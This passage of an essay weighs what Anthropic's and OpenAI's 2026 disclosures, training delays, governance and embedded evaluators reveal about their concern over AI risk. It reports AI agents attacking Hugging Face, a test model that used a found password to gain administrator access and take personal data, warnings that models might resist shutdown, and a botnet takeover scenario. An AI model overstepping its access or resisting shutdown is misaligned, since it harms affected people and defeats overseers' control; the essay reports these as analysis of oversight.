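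The test results gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait. Businesses give agents access to their files, accounts and code, and few would want one that exceeds its instructions. A developer that had never thought about catastrophe might shelve such a model, just as a carmaker delays a car with unreliable brakes. With the September pause still in force, releasing a model known to overstep its limits would also have been hard to defend to a regulator or a court.

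Still, OpenAI acted on private test results before the model had caused any known public harm, and few outsiders would have known about those results if it had released the model. Its decision is therefore better evidence of concern than the July pause. If 80 percent of worried developers and 50 percent of unworried ones would have shelved the model, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, compared with about 1.4 for a pause after a public attack. The gap would have been wider if OpenAI had made the same decision in June, before its agents had attacked anyone.

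## Anthropic's delayed model: what investors and the public were told

Anthropic delayed one of its models in the autumn of 2026, the same season it first sold shares on the stock market. During those months it described AI risk to governments and the public in two essays by Dario Amodei, and to investors in a prospectus. Investors could sue if the prospectus misled them and they lost money, while governments and the public could do little more than trust the company less if an essay misled them. An outsider can compare the two accounts to see which claims Anthropic made in the document where a false statement could cost it billions.

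| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 26 October | Anthropic makes its share prospectus public |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds third-quarter results and its contractual obligations |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay and announces the delay |

### What the public heard in September

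In the first essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

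Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would let outside evaluators work inside their organizations, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that the second step needed the whole industry.

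Anthropic had sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), so he already had investors to think about.

### What a misleading prospectus can cost

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a registration statement before it offers shares to the American public, and most of that document is the prospectus that buyers read. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) falls under this law. Section 11 of the Act lets buyers sue if the statement misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would think important. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the company had a duty to disclose, or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

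WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion, and Financer's *Anthropic IPO* gives the price as $83 a share. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious fact and the price fell to $50 when it came out. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. Even a 1 percent chance of paying that much is an expected loss of $320 million, compared with an expected fine of $200,000 in the earlier example of a developer that breaks its safety framework in California.

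The law does less to deter exaggerating a risk than understating one, though. Suppose Anthropic had instead exaggerated a risk, and investors had believed it and paid only $70. When the danger failed to appear, the price would have risen, leaving buyers no loss to sue over. The company would have raised less money, but only if investors took the warning seriously. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

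Including a general warning of catastrophe therefore does a developer little harm, while leaving it out is risky. If 99 percent of worried developers and 95 percent of unworried ones would include one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so the warning is very weak evidence that a developer is worried.

A company takes a bigger risk when it makes a specific claim about its business, which is either true or false on the day it files. A general warning doesn't always protect it either. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned investors only that privacy failures could occur when it allegedly knew that one already had.

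Statements of belief are harder to challenge in court. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. So if investors sued a developer that had told them it believed its safeguards were adequate, a court could make the developer hand over internal messages showing what its leaders had thought. This is one of the few ways an outsider could see a developer's private belief directly, but it would first take a fall in the share price and a lawsuit that got past its early stages.

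Grossman's argument about silence requires a later check on what was disclosed, and lawsuits roughly provide one for a prospectus. Silence about a material fact is therefore more informative in a prospectus than in a safety framework. But a disclosure reveals less about a company's motives when it is required. If a worried company and an unworried one must both report a training delay, the report is good evidence of the delay but reveals little about how either company views risk.

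### Ninety-four pages of warnings

Anthropic filled about 94 pages of its prospectus with risk factors. It acknowledged that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might "resist shutdown", CBS News reports. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* quotes a warning that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic incident could do so much damage that the company could not buy insurance to cover it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

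Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The gap exists because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If an accident destroyed Anthropic, someone who had paid $83 for a share would lose $83, whether the accident did $2 trillion or $200 trillion of damage to the world. Securities law therefore gives the company no reason to say which amount it thinks more likely.

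Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus and mostly treats keeping models aligned with human aims as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and that it downplayed both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Amodei's essays warn of catastrophe much more vividly than the prospectus does. If Anthropic talked about catastrophe mainly to impress investors, the prospectus would have been the obvious place for such warnings. The difference also counts against treating the essays as a complete account of how the company thinks. Legal caution may explain part of it, since a forecast that a swarm could seize the internet within a year could lead people to ask what the company is doing to prevent it.

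The list of risks had grown since the summer. Reuters saw a draft with roughly 80 pages of risk factors, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Securities and Exchange Commission officials often ask companies to expand their disclosures during the confidential review, and companies also add new developments on their own, the National Law Review explains, so the extra pages are not a reliable measure of growing alarm.

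### What investors heard about slowing down

Anthropic told investors and the public the same thing on one important point. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but that any other pacing has to apply across the industry. Amodei had said the same in his September essay. This position pleases investors but disappoints many of the people who most wanted Anthropic to slow down, so the fact that Amodei stated it publicly is decent evidence that Anthropic means it.

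The accounts differ more on AI that speeds up AI research. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets there. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the company's warning to investors that its growing use of AI in research might advance its models faster than its safety work. The company added that a model could pass its flaws to its successors in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

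A company could sincerely hold both views. If it expects its rivals to go ahead regardless, it may go ahead too and still want a law that stops everyone. In that case, the essay describes the rule Anthropic would like, and the prospectus describes what it plans to do without one. The prospectus deserves more weight in predicting what Anthropic will do in the next year or two, because investors could sue if it misstated the business plan.

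Anthropic also told investors fairly directly that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In the earlier draft, it had said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to compete.

Anthropic disclosed less about how much it spends on safety. The draft prospectus contained no figure, according to the Indian Express. In a blog post that September, the company said that during a sample week in July, safety had received 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development and 12 percent of the computing for research done by AI. A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence of its priorities over a year. An annual figure in a prospectus would have been much stronger evidence.

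### One delay or two

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company wanted to better protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft, and warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

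The same filing contained embarrassing details about four models that reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An outside testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. An early version of one model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected, so several organisations could contradict the filing's account if it were false.

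Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the reasons were better security and better alignment. Press accounts don't make clear whether the two announcements concern the same model. If they do, the November announcement partly extended a delay that investors already knew about, and an outsider should count one sacrifice instead of two. Delays to two different training runs in a single season would be stronger evidence of concern.

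The dates also matter legally. Buyers could argue that Anthropic had left out a material fact only if it had settled on a new delay before it sold its shares on 19 November and the prospectus did not cover it. Either way, buyers had no loss to claim because the share price rose on the announcement, and this kind of lawsuit succeeds only when the omitted fact turns out to be bad news.

### Who can overrule the Trust

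A developer's statements predict its conduct only while the people who made them stay in charge. Anthropic stated in the prospectus who is in charge.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One vote a share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
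| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Mostly strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost no votes |

The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. An employee's share of the Class E vote depends almost entirely on how much stock that employee has pledged to charity. Under Anthropic's current safety policy, the Trust must approve some decisions to go ahead because of rivals' models. Outsiders who rely on that rule are therefore relying partly on the founders and employees not to overrule the Trust.

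The arrangement does protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to move faster, because the public can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters. It also makes a sudden change of leadership less likely. The founders lose their special share only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days in a row, and then only after another 450 days. If each founder had a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that fewer than three would remain after three years would be about 2 percent. The comparable chance was 27 percent in the earlier example, where a single event could hand control to people with different aims.

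Once enough founders have left, the Trust will have much more power. Mowshowitz doubts that this would do much for safety, because he thinks the Trust is good for corporate governance but wasn't built to oversee AI risk. Founders who stay can still change their minds, especially when their company has obligations to meet. Anthropic's November amendment put its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion.

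### The promises of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would block models that passed certain capability thresholds until their safeguards were adequate. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. Besides the delay, these included a hold on the general release of new frontier models and a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

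| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | When the finished model comes out | The original start date and the real one |
| Hold general release of new frontier models | Whether Anthropic releases one | Which models were ready to sell |
| Wait 14 days before a model helps build its successor | Nothing | When staff first use it for that work |
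| Stop if Anthropic came to think safe development impossible | Whether it stops | What its leaders believe |

The release hold is the easiest to check, because a general release is public. Anthropic could still dispute whether a model counts as new or frontier, much as xAI said its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model.

The 14-day wait is almost invisible from outside Anthropic, but it may still matter. If a new model arrived every seven weeks, Anthropic's usual rate under its earlier safety policies, its researchers would spend two of every seven weeks without their newest model. They would still have the previous one, so how much the wait slows their work depends on how much better each model is than the last.

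Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop reveals almost nothing about the company's private view of risk. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". This promise depends on what the company believes, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it, and the doubter, the proceeder and the pauser could all make it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or why he would notice if it were not.

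The promise would tell outsiders more if Anthropic named the evidence that would change its mind. The pledge to pause that Anthropic removed in February had loopholes, but it at least referred to tests and safeguards.

Amodei's factual claims have firmer support than they had in September. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, anyone who traded on a knowingly false statement about a training delay and lost money could sue for fraud. Investors would have to prove intent or recklessness, which Section 11 does not require, but the legal risk is large enough that Anthropic very probably did delay the run. That risk doesn't establish whether the run would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

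### Letting evaluators in

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar complaint about the summer's pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" but had so far made only ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's main answer to this complaint is embedded evaluators. In September, Amodei promised them ongoing, "employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI soon made the same promise.

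By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. METR, which he had named as a suitable organisation, had by then reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Outsiders could not have worked this out from product releases alone.

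Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says neither company has provided the full access it promised. He accepts that this can happen without bad faith, since even a company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect.

Evaluators' access greatly affects how much weight an outsider can give a company's later claims. Suppose 90 percent of companies that kept a 14-day wait would say so, and 60 percent of those that skipped it would claim the same. The claim would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the company waited from 50 to 60 percent. If evaluators would catch and publicly contradict 80 percent of the false claims, only 12 percent of the companies that skipped the wait would make the claim without being contradicted. An uncontradicted claim would then have a ratio of 7.5 and raise the estimate to 88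 percent. If limited access meant that evaluators caught only 30 percent of false claims, the ratio would be about 2.1 and the estimate would rise to 68 percent.

This assumes that the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval and that the company can't quietly end the arrangement. Bank supervisors have legal powers of this kind, but evaluators invited in by a company depend on its continued cooperation.

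A developer's agreement to the scheme is also some evidence that it expects to keep its promises, even before anyone has checked. Every developer faces a similar risk to its trade secrets, but one that expects to break its promises has more to fear from people who can watch it do so. As in Spence's example, outsiders learn from this difference. They learn less if a company can admit evaluators and then cite trade secrets to keep them away from whatever would embarrass it.

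### What the delay cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Anthropic also relies on new models for revenue. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter.

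The company's growth can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the loss. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. If the delay left Anthropic permanently six weeks behind that growth path, its revenue would be about 16 percent lower, or some $2.6 billion a quarter. The true figure is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models, use the chips for other work, and perhaps make up some of the time later.

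Even if the delay stopped all of Anthropic's work for six weeks, the company would still make about 77 percent more progress over a year than at its old speed, assuming METR's estimate applied to all of that work.

A sceptic can point out that Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after collecting its $81 billion, when the news could no longer lower the offering price. The June call for a slowdown had come days after the company's confidential filing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also describes this sequence. An innocent explanation for the November timing is that American rules discourage companies from promoting themselves outside the prospectus while they are selling shares. Better protection for model weights would also help Anthropic commercially, and a visible sacrifice strengthens Amodei's case for laws that would bind his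 rivals.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. The rise is only weak evidence that the company gained more than it gave up. The shares had been trading for only seven days, too few to show how much they normally moved, and the price also reflected everything else investors learned between Friday's close and Monday's. They may have liked the prospect of regulation that small competitors would struggle to meet, or inferred that the next model must be powerful. Even if the delay itself pushed the price up, Anthropic could not have been sure beforehand that it would, because it had just warned investors that delays could hurt the company.

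Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses in July and September. Suppose a worried company in Anthropic's position had a 50 percent chance of announcing such a delay, and an unworried one had a 20 percent chance, mostly for security and publicity. The likelihood ratio would be 2.5, so an outsider who started at even odds would now put the chance that Anthropic is worried at about 71 percent.

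Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first delay that the company is worried, because it would attract less praise and rivals would have had longer to catch up. If Anthropic starts the run on time instead, outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether the safety work was finished.
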